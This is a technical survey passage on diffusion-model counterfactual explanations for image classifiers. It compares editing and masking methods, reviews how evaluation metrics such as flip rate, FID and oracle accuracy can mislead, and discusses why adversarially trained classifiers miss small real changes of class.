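Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, compared editing pixels with editing a compressed code. They studied a network that predicts age as a number, so their edits aim for a target age instead of a target class, 80 for faces labelled young and 10 for faces labelled old. Their pixel method adapts ACE. Their other method uses a diffusion autoencoder, which stores the main content of an image in a short code and the remaining detail in a separate noise image. They edit only the code.

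| Measure on CelebA-HQ | Pixel editing | Code editing |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes changed | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Facial similarity to the original | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| FID | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Disagreement with a second age predictor | 0.260 | 0.184 |

The last row gives the average gap between the two networks' predictions for the edited faces, with ages rescaled to between 0 and 1. The pixel edits stayed closer to the originals, but more of their effect was specific to the network under study. They mostly changed skin texture, while the code edits also changed face shape and added accessories. Some of the loss of facial similarity is appropriate, since a face changes a great deal between the ages of 20 and 80.

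Code editing was more realistic than pixel editing on some datasets, but on synthetic pictures of coloured squares it lost the fine grain of the originals. Its FID there was 121.9, compared with 38.1 for pixel editing, and it altered the background nearly three times as much.

Ha and Bender also tried different distance penalties for code editing. When they penalised changes in pixels, the image and the predicted age barely changed. An L1 penalty on the code allowed larger changes and gave more meaningful edits. Many of these edits added glasses to make young people look older. Glasses change many pixels, so a pixel penalty discourages them, although a viewer sees only one simple change. To test the effect of glasses, Ha and Bender used a separate image editor to add them to a few photographs, and the predicted age rose by seven years on average. A strict pixel penalty could have hidden this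 weakness in the network.

Editing a compressed code makes it harder to leave the rest of the picture unchanged, because the decoder may not reproduce even the unedited parts exactly. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) address this before the search begins by adjusting the decoder's weights and the background's part of the code for each photograph until the decoded background matches the original.

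### Limiting the edit to part of the image

Another way to keep an edit small is to allow changes in only part of the picture. ACE chooses that part after its attack has finished:

1. It adds up the absolute differences between the attacked image and the original over the three colour channels, and divides by the largest result.
2. It widens the areas of change with a square of 15 by 15 pixels, and keeps everything above a threshold (0.15 for CelebA). This gives a mask $m$, which is 1 where the edit may stay and 0 elsewhere.
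3. It adds noise to the attacked image and denoises it again. Before each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph at the same noise level:

$$x_t' = m\, x_t + (1 - m)\, x_t^{orig}$$

The repeated denoising blends the edited area into its surroundings. For smiles in CelebA, repainting reduced the number of changed attributes from 3.48 to 2.94 and FID from 1.87 to 1.27, while the flip rate stayed at 99.8% or above. The diffusion filter had also changed features such as hair, but these contributed little to the flip, so repainting could restore them with little effect on the flip rate.

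This mask depends on the size of the pixel changes, not on their effect on the classifier. Luu and colleagues point out that the filter may alter an irrelevant background more than the attack alters the decisive feature. ACE would then keep the background change and could erase the decisive one. Their own method, ECED, chooses the region in advance from a heat map of the areas that the classifier uses to recognise the original class, and sets the gradient to zero everywhere else. If some of the gradient lies inside the region, the remaining gradient points less than 90° away from the full one, so a small enough step along it still raises the target class's score.

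Sobieski and colleagues' method, RCSB, treats the edit as filling in a missing part of a photograph, using a relative of the diffusion model trained for that task. Only the missing part contains noise, so the classifier can use the intact surroundings from the start. The classifier's gradient steers the filling towards the target class. RCSB usually starts partway through the process, which keeps some of the original content in the part being filled.

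RCSB can choose the region automatically, using an attribution method that scores each pixel by its importance to the prediction. High-scoring pixels tend to be scattered, so RCSB adds up the scores in small square cells and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the picture. When editing 10% of the picture, RCSB flipped 94.7% of predictions between zebras and sorrel horses, with an FID of 8.0. DVCE flipped 57.8%, with an FID of 33.1. When RCSB edited 30% of the picture with weaker guidance, it flipped 99.7% and its FID rose to 13.0. Part of RCSB's advantage in FID comes from leaving at least 70% of every picture unchanged.

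A user can also outline an object or draw a region by hand. Sobieski and colleagues could change the prediction from "cat" to "tiger" by giving tiger colouring to either the paws or the snout. They argue that the region constraint allows certain conclusions about the cause of the new prediction. This is true in a narrow sense, because nothing outside the region has changed and so the cause must lie inside it. But the edit doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on that region.

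In one experiment, RCSB edited photographs inside randomly chosen freeform masks that covered 10% to 20% of the picture. It still flipped 87.6% of predictions between zebras and sorrel horses, and about 97% for each of the two pairs of cat species and breeds. If the method can flip the prediction by editing almost any region, a flip in one chosen region is weak evidence that the classifier relies on that region in particular. Comparing how large an edit each region needs to flip the prediction would be more informative.

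RCSB keeps the region fixed throughout the edit, whereas MaskDiME (Guo and colleagues, February 2026) reselects it at every denoising step. For smiles, MaskDiME selects the 5% of pixels with the largest classifier gradients and slightly widens the selected areas. It changes the noisy image only there and restores the rest from the original photograph. A second, smaller mask limits which changes appear in the clean image that the classifier receives. Guo and colleagues added it because, with a single mask, the classifier's gradient weakened as the image approached the target class, and the terms that hold the image near the original dominated. In their comparison, replacing a fixed mask with the two moving masks lowered FID from 4.21 to 0.71 and the number of changed attributes from 2.98 to 2.78.

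FiRe (August 2026) needs a different kind of mask because it builds up a change over several adjustments at the same noise level, and an area that dropped out of the mask halfway through would lose its unfinished change. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep an area editable once the program has selected it, and use a separate soft-edged mask to control what appears in the finished picture. They tested the masks on smiles in CelebA-HQ before adding early stopping. Without a mask, the edits changed 2.95 attributes on average and flipped 95.2% of predictions. A mask like MaskDiME's reduced the number of attributes to 1.75 but also lowered the flip rate to 93.7%. FiRe's own masks changed 1.44 attributes and flipped 99.9% of predictions.

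The following figures for smiles in CelebA come from Zeng and colleagues, who took most of the results for earlier methods from previous papers.

| Method | Flip rate | Attributes changed | Facial similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.72 | 0.73 | 3.17 |
| ACE with L1 | 97.6% | 2.94 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.24 | 0.91 | 2.98 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 2.78 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
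| FiRe | 100% | 1.71 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

MaskDiME is faster than DiME and uses about a tenth as much memory as ACE or RCSB. FiRe needs about an eighth as many arithmetic operations as MaskDiME, not counting the training of FiRe's generator. But the ranking changes on ImageNet, where MaskDiME flipped more predictions between zebras and sorrel horses than RCSB did (99.7% compared with 94.7%), though its FID was four times as high. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are noisier when there are many classes, so their mask may select the wrong area.

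None of the measures in this table is a norm. The attribute counts and facial similarity come from other trained networks, which are themselves insensitive to some changes. For example, a network that recognises people should give similar results for the same person in different surroundings, so it may not detect a background change that a pixel norm would measure.

### Is the smallest edit the best explanation?

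Bender and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much weight on making edits as small as possible. They describe a face that the classifier places on the border between smiling and serious. A faint mixture of unrelated pixel changes could push it over the border, but an obvious change to the mouth alone would tell a viewer more. The smallest edit is also more likely to exploit a local quirk of the classifier, as in the example of slightly darker blond hair.

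They prefer edits that are sparse in features that people can name. To measure this, they take the change in each of 40 facial attribute scores and compute

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{average size of the other 39 changes}}{\text{size of the largest change}}$$

An edit that changes one score by 2 has a sparsity of 1, while an edit that changes all 40 scores by 0.3 has a sparsity of 0. The second edit also has a slightly smaller L2 norm over the scores (1.9 compared with 2), but its L1 norm is much larger (12 compared with 2). The objection is therefore strongest against L2 and against measuring in pixels, and weaker against keeping edits small in general.

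Sparsity cannot replace a limit on size, because doubling every change leaves the sparsity score the same. Bender and colleagues keep such limits in their method, SCE, which uses an L1 penalty and applies ACE's repainting after every update instead of only at the end. When they removed both limits in a test on their synthetic images of squares, SCE still flipped every prediction, but sparsity fell from 95% to 62%. Retraining the classifier with these edits removed 69% of its errors, compared with 93% for the full method's edits.

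On ordinary face photographs, neither SCE nor ACE made consistently sparser edits. ACE scored 79% and SCE 76% for smiles, and the scores were reversed for blond hair. But when the researchers added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling in the training data, SCE scored 73% and ACE 29%.

Small edits are still useful for finding where a decision changes. A broad grin can show that the classifier responds to the mouth, but only a series of smaller changes to the mouth shows how much of a smile changes the decision. The norm is also worth measuring for edits that change the class, even though it matches meaning poorly. Adversarial training limits the size of changes by their norm, so a researcher needs an edit's norm to know whether training taught the classifier to ignore changes of that size.

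## How does one check that a counterfactual is good?

A small edit can still fail to flip the prediction, look unnatural, or leave the true class in doubt. Researchers usually check for these faults with automatic scores, because they make thousands of edits, too many for people to inspect. Each of the common scores misses some kind of bad edit.

### Flip rate and the failures it hides

The flip rate is the fraction of attempted edits that the classifier under study assigns to the target class. It does not measure whether the edits are small or realistic. Other scores do, but researchers often calculate them from the successful edits alone, which makes them misleading when the flip rate is low. The easiest photographs to flip are probably those closest to the decision boundary, because they need the least change. A method that flips only those will appear to make small, realistic edits.

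Jeanneret and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 when they compared DiME with DiVE. The DiVE paper gave no flip rate, and its scores covered only successful counterfactuals. When they reran DiVE, it flipped only 44.6% of smile predictions. They then let it search for 100 steps, which raised the flip rate but made the other scores worse.

| Smile edits on CelebA | DiVE, original settings | DiVE, 100 steps | DiME |
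|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 44.6% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| FID (lower is better) | 29.4 | 36.8 | 3.17 |
| Faces still recognised as the same person | 97.3% | 73.4% | 98.3% |

With its original settings, DiVE seemed to preserve identity almost as well as DiME. Some of the later drop may come from larger changes to faces whose classification had already flipped, as well as from the harder faces that the longer search added. Comparing methods only on photographs whose classification they all flipped would remove the advantage of skipping hard cases.

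A method can also have a low flip rate because whoever ran the comparison chose poor settings for it. With its default settings, DiME flipped only 41% of predictions on CelebA-HQ. Jeanneret and colleagues strengthened its guidance before comparing it with ACE, and the rate rose to 97%.

### FID and untouched pixels

To calculate FID, the usual score for realism, a program runs the edited images and a set of real ones through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features for each set:

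$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_{real} - \mu_{edit} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{real} + \Sigma_{edit} - 2(\Sigma_{real}\Sigma_{edit})^{1/2}\big)$$

If edited images are compared with their own originals, a method that returns every photograph unchanged gets a perfect score of zero. A method that leaves most pixels untouched gets much of the same benefit. For ACE, Jeanneret and colleagues therefore split the photographs into two halves, edited one half, and compared the edits with the other. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

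| Edits | Method | FID | Split-set FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 |
| | ACE with L1 | 1.27 | 3.97 |
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| | ACE with L1 | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| Age, CelebA-HQ | DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| | ACE with L2 | 16.4 | 28.2 |

On CelebA-HQ smiles, DiME's FID was more than five times ACE's, but its split-set FID was only about 1.4 times as high. On age, using split-set FID reversed the ranking. Split-set FID may make the methods look more similar than they are, because even two halves of a set of real photographs have an FID above zero, and this adds to every method's score. It also doesn't penalise a method that changes nothing.

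Augustin and colleagues use a stricter version for DVCE. They divide the ImageNet classes into two groups and edit photographs from each group towards similar classes in the other. They then compare the edits with real training photographs from the target group. Unedited photographs score badly, with an average FID of 41.5, because they show the wrong classes. DVCE scored 17.6, a method that searches the pixels directly with a robust classifier scored 25.6, and Blended Diffusion scored 27.9.

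FID also depends on the number of images compared. DiME scored 3.17 in its main experiment but about 50 on a small subset of faces. To compare variants of DiME fairly, Jeanneret and colleagues used the same number of successful edits for each and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

Even an accurate measure of realism would assess only part of what makes a counterfactual a good explanation. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not.

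### Measuring closeness with other networks

For faces, a common check is whether a face-recognition network still matches the edited face to the original. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and two faces count as the same person if the cosine similarity of their lists exceeds 0.5. On CelebA smiles, DiME and ACE had similar pass rates (98.3% and 99.9%) but different average similarities (0.73 and 0.87). Jeanneret and colleagues therefore report the average, which they call face similarity.

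For other photographs, SimSiam, a network trained without labels, replaces the face network. Its scores need a baseline too, because pairs of random faces already average a similarity of 0.43.

LPIPS also compares images through a trained network, but patch by patch, and a lower score means the images are closer. Researchers also use it to check diversity by comparing repeated edits of one photograph, where a higher score is better. DiME scored 0.213 and ACE 0.110, but Jeanneret and colleagues point out that some of DiME's variety comes from the background, which should not have changed.

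A slight shift of the whole picture is also a problem for pixel-based checks, because it changes many pixels without altering the scene. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* therefore aligns the edited image with the original before counting the pixels that changed.

### When an edit should change several attributes

For faces, another measure of closeness is the mean number of attributes that change, as labelled by a separate network. Researchers usually treat a low count as good, but Jeanneret and colleagues object that this can reward a method for hiding what the classifier relies on. If a classifier recognises smiles partly by high cheekbones, an edit that reveals this has to change both the smile and the cheekbones. A method that changes only the mouth gets a better score but hides the classifier's reliance on cheekbones.

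They propose a measure called Correlation Difference. Let $M_q(x)$ be the edit of photograph $x$ aimed at attribute $q$, and let $O_a$ be 1 if the labelling network finds attribute $a$ and 0 if it does not. The change in attribute $a$ is

$$\delta_a(x) = O_a(M_q(x)) - O_a(x)$$

which is 1 if the edit adds the attribute, −1 if it removes it, and 0 otherwise. Across all successful edits, they calculate the correlation $c^M_{qa}$ between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$. They compare it with $c_{qa}$, the correlation between the two attributes in the dataset's own labels, and add up the gaps:

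$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \left| c_{qa} - c^M_{qa} \right|$$

Suppose smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.6 in the labels. A method whose edits change the two together with the same correlation adds nothing to the total, while one that never changes the cheekbones adds 0.6, so a lower total is better.

On CelebA smiles, DiME changed an average of 3.72 attributes, about 20% fewer than the 4.63 changed by the longer DiVE search. DiME's Correlation Difference was less than 3% better, at 2.30 compared with 2.36. Which method is better can even depend on the measure. On CelebA-HQ smiles, ACE with L1 changed fewer attributes than DiME (1.56 compared with 2.63) but had a worse Correlation Difference (2.61 compared with 1.82).

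Correlation Difference has its own weakness, because it compares the edits with the dataset and not with the classifier. If a classifier does not use cheekbones, the correct edit leaves them unchanged, but the score penalises it. A generator trained on the same photographs may also reproduce their correlations without guidance from the classifier. This happened in one of the ACE experiments, where passing the attacked images through the diffusion filter once more, with no further guidance, improved the Correlation Difference from 3.05 to 1.68. The number of changed attributes barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.43.

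### Asking a second classifier about the true class

None of these scores measures whether the edited picture shows the target class. The classifier under study can't be used to check this if it guided the edit, because the search was designed to change its output. Researchers therefore often use a separate classifier, called an oracle, that played no part in the edit. Oracle accuracy is the share of edits that the oracle assigns to the target class.

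An oracle can make the same mistakes as the other classifier, especially if both were trained on the same photographs. The distilled copy used to compute Bender and colleagues' non-adversarial rate is an extreme case.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used oracles to evaluate DVCE's approach systematically. They took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes and edited each towards 11 target classes, using seven classifiers and four variants of the method, for a total of 92,400 edits. The table covers only the standard variant and the closest target for each source class, such as leopard for cheetah. The oracle column gives the lowest and highest results from the other classifiers in the first five rows.

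| Classifier guiding the edit | Flip rate | Oracle accuracy | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 0.38 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 0.32 |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 99% | 36–57% | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 0.29 |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 0.29 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 0.34 |
| Network with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0.26 |

Most of the edits made for standard classifiers flipped the classifier that guided them but not the oracles. Väth and colleagues had expected the method to produce valid, close and realistic edits even for these classifiers. They conclude that many of the edits were adversarial examples, and that this should lower a user's trust in the classifiers rather than in the method.

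The oracle figures should be read with the oracles' own errors in mind. The robust ResNet-50 classifies only 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly, so it would probably reject many perfect edits. ConvNeXt, which is right 87.8% of the time, accepted 64% of the Swin transformer's edits, while the robust network accepted 30%. The robust network was also used in cone projection, so it influenced every edit it evaluated and was not an independent check.

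The network with random weights served as a control. Its gradients carry no information about any class, so Väth and colleagues expected no meaningful changes. Yet the oracles assigned the target class to 14% to 23% of its edits. The robust helper caused this, since the figure fell to between 0% and 4% without cone projection. The random network's edits also had the best LPIPS in the table, although they can't be used to explain the network. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any edit that does not flip the classifier under study, which would have removed all of these edits.

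Väth and colleagues also expected cone projection to be essential for avoiding adversarial examples. Removing it lowered oracle accuracy by 26 to 39 percentage points for the four classifiers from AlexNet to Swin, while their flip rates fell by only 1 to 19 points. They take this as confirmation, but the control shows that the features the oracles respond to may come from the helper.

As predicted, the one-step estimate of the clean image mattered most for classifiers that had not been trained on noisy images. Without it, the flip rate dropped from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 35% for Swin, but hardly changed for the robust network and the one trained on noisy images. AlexNet was an exception, with a drop of only 8 percentage points.

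Their last prediction was that edits towards distant classes, such as from an animal to a food, would fail or be adversarial. AlexNet is a clear example of the adversarial case. Its flip rate for distant targets was still 96%, but the oracles recognised the target class in only 18% to 22% of the edits.

SimCLR is self-supervised, so it learned its features from unlabelled images. Its flip rate was about 45%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between source classes. Väth and colleagues suggest that its features are less suited to the classification task, and that its gradients may disagree strongly with the robust helper's. The second explanation has some support, since removing cone projection raised SimCLR's flip rate by 12 points. But oracle accuracy also fell, so the additional flips were mostly adversarial.

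Based on these results, they recommend reporting flip rate, oracle accuracy, LPIPS and FID together. They advise against the oracle score, which measures how often the two classifiers agree, because a failed edit counts as a success if both still classify the edited cheetah as a cheetah.

### Asking people

People aren't sensitive to invisible noise as networks are, so they are the best judges of whether an ordinary object has changed class, though what their answers show depends on the question. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields, none of whom worked on counterfactuals, about edits made by DVCE and two other methods. The researchers saw the original photograph, the name of the target class and one edit from each method. For each of three descriptions, they selected every edit that fitted it.

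| Description | DVCE | Pixel search with a robust classifier | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Looks realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Shows subtle but understandable changes | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion's images looked the most realistic partly because the method sometimes failed to make the change. In one attempt to turn a siamang, a kind of ape, into a gorilla, it left the photograph as it was. The result looked realistic to 80% of participants, and 20% saw meaningful gorilla features. A realistic appearance is therefore little evidence of a good counterfactual unless the class has also changed.

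The study used a robust classifier to guide all the edits, so it did not test the cone-projected edits that DVCE makes for standard classifiers. Knowing the target class may also have helped participants find its features. A stricter test is to have people label the images without being told the intended answer, as Tramèr and colleagues did with altered handwritten digits. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses the same approach for edited photographs, including animals with an unusual number of legs. Two people label each image, and the researchers keep it only if both choose the intended label. This filter removes ambiguous images but may also leave a test set that is easier than the full set of edits.

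Other studies test whether an edit helps people understand something. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) introduces DiffEx, a method that searches for named attributes that affect a classifier. In one of its two user studies, 50 participants rated from one to five how well an edit changed the intended attribute and left others alone. In the other, 35 participants looked at edited bird photographs and chose which of four attributes, such as beak colour, best explained the edit. People in the DiffEx condition also saw the attribute a vision-language model had assigned to the edit, while those using an older method, Grad-CAM, saw only a heat map. This made the task much easier with DiffEx, so a higher score would not show that its edits were clearer. The paper's supplement defends user studies as the main evaluation on the grounds that there is no universally accepted benchmark for explanations.

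Teaching experiments give participants a task with correct answers. In *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), which does not use diffusion edits, people learned to tell bird species apart from counterfactual explanations and then took a test. The researchers deliberately chose images on which their method did better by their own measure of matching body parts, so the result shows that matching parts can help, but not how much the method helps on typical images. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) used diffusion edits in six domains, including butterflies and medical images, and taught people to distinguish similar classes significantly better than traditional approaches. This is good evidence that the edits show real differences between classes, but weaker evidence about any particular classifier, since people can learn to recognise a butterfly without knowing how a classifier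 recognises it.

Automatic scores may be poor substitutes for people's opinions of an explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 85 counterfactuals from 167 participants. The counterfactuals changed tabular data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, not images. Participants judged whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

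Liedeker and colleagues compared the average rating with seven automatic measures, including the size of the change and an oracle score that multiplies two classifiers' probabilities for the target class. Over all the data, six of the seven had correlations with the ratings between -0.1 and 0.1. The seventh, which measures how much closer the edited case is to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class, had a correlation of 0.31. Several measures correlated moderately to strongly with the ratings on the mushroom data, but most of these correlations had the opposite sign on the obesity data, and none was significant on the heart disease data. Each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, so the study could reliably detect only strong correlations within a dataset.

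## Do adversarially trained classifiers notice small changes of class?

Adversarially trained classifiers often miss small changes of class when the perturbations allowed in training are large compared with the distance to the nearest image of another class. The best evidence comes from handwritten digits, because people labelled the edited images. Yeats and colleagues found a similar pattern in diffusion-edited photographs, but they checked the edits with a standard classifier instead of people, so other explanations are possible.

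### Digits that people relabelled

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the problem in networks without adversarial training. They built a classifier that turns an image of a digit into a list of numbers, ten of which are the class scores, and can turn any such list back into an image. They combined the scores from one digit with the remaining numbers from another and turned the combined list into an image. It looked like the second digit, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores as the first. The method also worked on ImageNet photographs, and a gradient search produced similar results with an ordinary network.

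They blame the usual training loss, which a network can minimise by finding enough evidence to name the class and ignoring the rest. To test this, they added a single pixel to every training digit, whose position gave away the class. An ordinary network labelled the training digits perfectly but got 73.8% of test digits wrong without the pixel. Adding a loss term that penalises class information outside the ten class scores reduced the error of their reversible network from 57.1% to 34.7%.

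Those images could differ from the originals by any amount. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied small changes, and classifiers with defences against adversarial examples. The same five researchers published a larger version of the study in 2020, with Tramèr as first author. Both versions use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each stored as 28 by 28 grey values between 0 and 1. The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which classifiers had become robust to large perturbations.

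The researchers made class-changing edits without using a diffusion model or the classifiers under test. For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits from other classes until it found a close match. It then changed the test digit to look more like the match. In the L0 version, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only the clusters needed for a convincing new digit, on average about 26 of the 784 pixels. In the L-infinity version, it could change every pixel's value towards that of the match, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

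Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They gave a new label to 55% of the automated L0 edits, 21% of the automated L-infinity edits with a limit of 0.3, and 37% of those with a limit of 0.4. They relabelled far more of the hand-made L-infinity edits with a limit of 0.4, at 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often classifiers agreed with people on the automated edits that had changed the label.

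| Classifier | L0 edits | L-infinity edits, limit 0.3 | L-infinity edits, limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary ABS, a different defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Robustness scores do not measure these failures because they count the original label as correct. Binary ABS has a reported accuracy of 60% under an ordinary attack with a limit of 0.4, but it agreed with people only 8% of the time on edits of the same size that changed the digit.

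Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that it will keep its correct prediction for 87% of MNIST test digits if no pixel changes by more than 0.4. Across all 100 automated edits of that size, some of which did not change the label people gave, the classifier gave the original label 96 times and agreed with people 63 times. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made edits, about as often as guessing would.

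A classifier that repeated the original label every time would get the same two scores, because people still gave the original label to 63% of the automated edits and 12% of the hand-made ones. The classifier gave a different label on only four automated edits, so it recognised at most four of the 37 that changed the label people gave. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees that the prediction stays the same, and the same prediction is wrong when the digit has changed.

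The comparison with the standard classifier is less reliable. In the 2019 version, the two adversarially trained classifiers have the same scores as in the table, but the standard classifier agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 edits and none of the L-infinity edits. By these scores, adversarial training with an L-infinity budget did no harm. The standard classifier's L0 score rose from 54% to 80% between the two versions, which is more than the 24 points between it and the L-infinity classifier in the table. The sample is also small. Only 21 edits with a limit of 0.3 changed the label, so the standard classifier's 33% represents seven images.

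Some of those digits were probably ambiguous too. According to the 2019 text, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 48 of the L0 edits and 14 of the L-infinity edits. The higher counts of 55 and 21 appear to include digits where the new label was merely the most common answer.

A second experiment avoided the problem of choosing a standard classifier for comparison. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested each version on the L-infinity edits. Agreement with people fell as the budget rose, and even budgets below 0.1 lowered it somewhat. The harm also extended to edits larger than the training budget. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 resisted only 6% of ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it missed more class changes of that size than a network without adversarial training.

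### When the budget reaches another class

Tramèr and colleagues explain the trade-off through the size of the smallest change that gives an image $x$ a different true class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert \delta \rVert : x + \delta \text{ truly belongs to another class}\}$$

If the training budget is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, some images within the budget show another class, and adversarial training teaches the classifier to give them the original label. If the budget is smaller, the classifier may still misclassify images with larger changes that don't alter the class. Such changes exist for almost any photograph because norms are a poor measure of changes in meaning. The value of $\varepsilon^*$ also differs between images, while training normally uses one budget for all of them.

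A simple classifier from the 2019 study shows how a defence can erase a change of digit. It rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying an image. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to black or white, so a change of less than about 0.5 rarely affects the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust to L-infinity perturbations. But someone could turn a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes with a value of 0.45. A person would see the 4, but rounding would delete the strokes and leave the 1.

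It is less obvious why such classifiers still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that datasets contain overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and are hard to change, but don't define the class. They show how this could happen with an artificial task. Let the class $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the first two features be

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/k) \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

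The sign of $x_1$ defines the true class. Each of the many other features is only slightly related to the class. In the world at large, $k$ is big. With $k = 100$, for example, $x_2$ matches the class 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But people who assemble datasets tend to leave out unusual cases, which makes incidental features match the class more consistently. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by lowering $k$ to just above 1. With $k = 1.1$, $x_2$ matches the class 95.5% of the time.

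A classifier that uses only $x_2$ then gets about 95% of the dataset right, and no L-infinity change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. A change of just over 0.5 can reverse the sign of $x_1$, so adversarial training with a budget of 0.99 favours the $x_2$ classifier over one that uses $x_1$. That same change reverses the true class, but the robust classifier's answer stays the same. The most accurate standard classifier has the opposite weakness, because it relies partly on the many weak features and a tiny change to all of them at once can alter its answer.

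Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as a likely example from MNIST. In handwriting generally, this number should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it remains useful after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

The artificial task also suggests a remedy. If the training data included examples with random values for $x_2$ and the weak features, only $x_1$ would predict the label. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues tried for a similar effect by rotating and shifting each digit before the adversarial attack. This made training with large budgets harder, as they expected, and the resulting classifiers agreed with people more often on the class-changing edits. But those trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than a classifier without adversarial training. Rotating and shifting a digit randomises its angle and position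 but does little to change features such as the number of bright pixels.

### Diffusion edits of photographs

Yeats and colleagues looked for the same failure in small colour photographs. They trained one type of WideResNet with a range of L2 budgets. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training budget $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
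| Untouched images | 93.08% | 91.33% | 84.87% | 76.23% | 66.21% | 58.37% |
| Under attack with L2 limit 0.5 | 5.75% | 45.06% | 54.73% | 54.53% | 52.34% | 47.53% |

Raising the budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered accuracy on untouched images by another 26.5 percentage points and gave no extra protection against this attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy fell only from 96.75% to 93.09% as the budget rose from 0 to 0.4.

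Yeats and colleagues report that robust classifiers lose accuracy even on their training images. A standard classifier fits nearly all of these images, but a robust one misclassifies some even without an attack. To find out which ones, they measured the average L2 distance from each of 10,000 training images to its diffusion edits. As the perturbation budget rose, the robust classifiers became more likely to misclassify images whose edits were close to the original, and less confident about them. Distance accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN.

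Yeats and colleagues then ran the classifiers on the edits. The robust classifiers' accuracy followed much the same trend on edits that kept the original class as on the original photographs, but it was very poor on edits towards another class. They also calculated how often a classifier gave the edited version of a photograph the same label, counting only photographs it had labelled correctly before the edit. Robust classifiers kept the same label much more often than standard ones.

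These two checks rule out some simple explanations. If robust classifiers just had trouble with images from a diffusion model, they should also have failed on the edits that kept the class. Low general accuracy would produce many kinds of errors, but these classifiers tended to make one kind, returning the original label.

In a further experiment, Yeats and colleagues applied their diffusion method to images that had already been edited by following a robust classifier's gradient. These images needed larger changes to reach another class than the original photographs did, so the gradient had apparently moved them away from the borders between classes. This fits the finding about confidence, since a classifier that is unsure near those borders can become more confident when an image moves away from them.

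### The collapse on SVHN

Adversarial training on SVHN failed completely at budgets of 0.5 and above. Yeats and colleagues noticed that many class-changing edits on SVHN lie at an L2 distance of about 1 from their originals, twice the lowest budget at which training failed, and they suggest that the two facts may be connected.

If a photograph of the digit 1 and a nearly identical photograph of the digit 7 are a distance of 1 apart, an attack with a budget of 0.5 can move each image halfway to the other, where they meet. Training then requires the classifier to label the same image both "1" and "7". With a smaller budget, the two attacks can't reach the same image. With a budget above 1, the attack on the 1 can reach the photograph of the 7, and training teaches the classifier to label that photograph "1".

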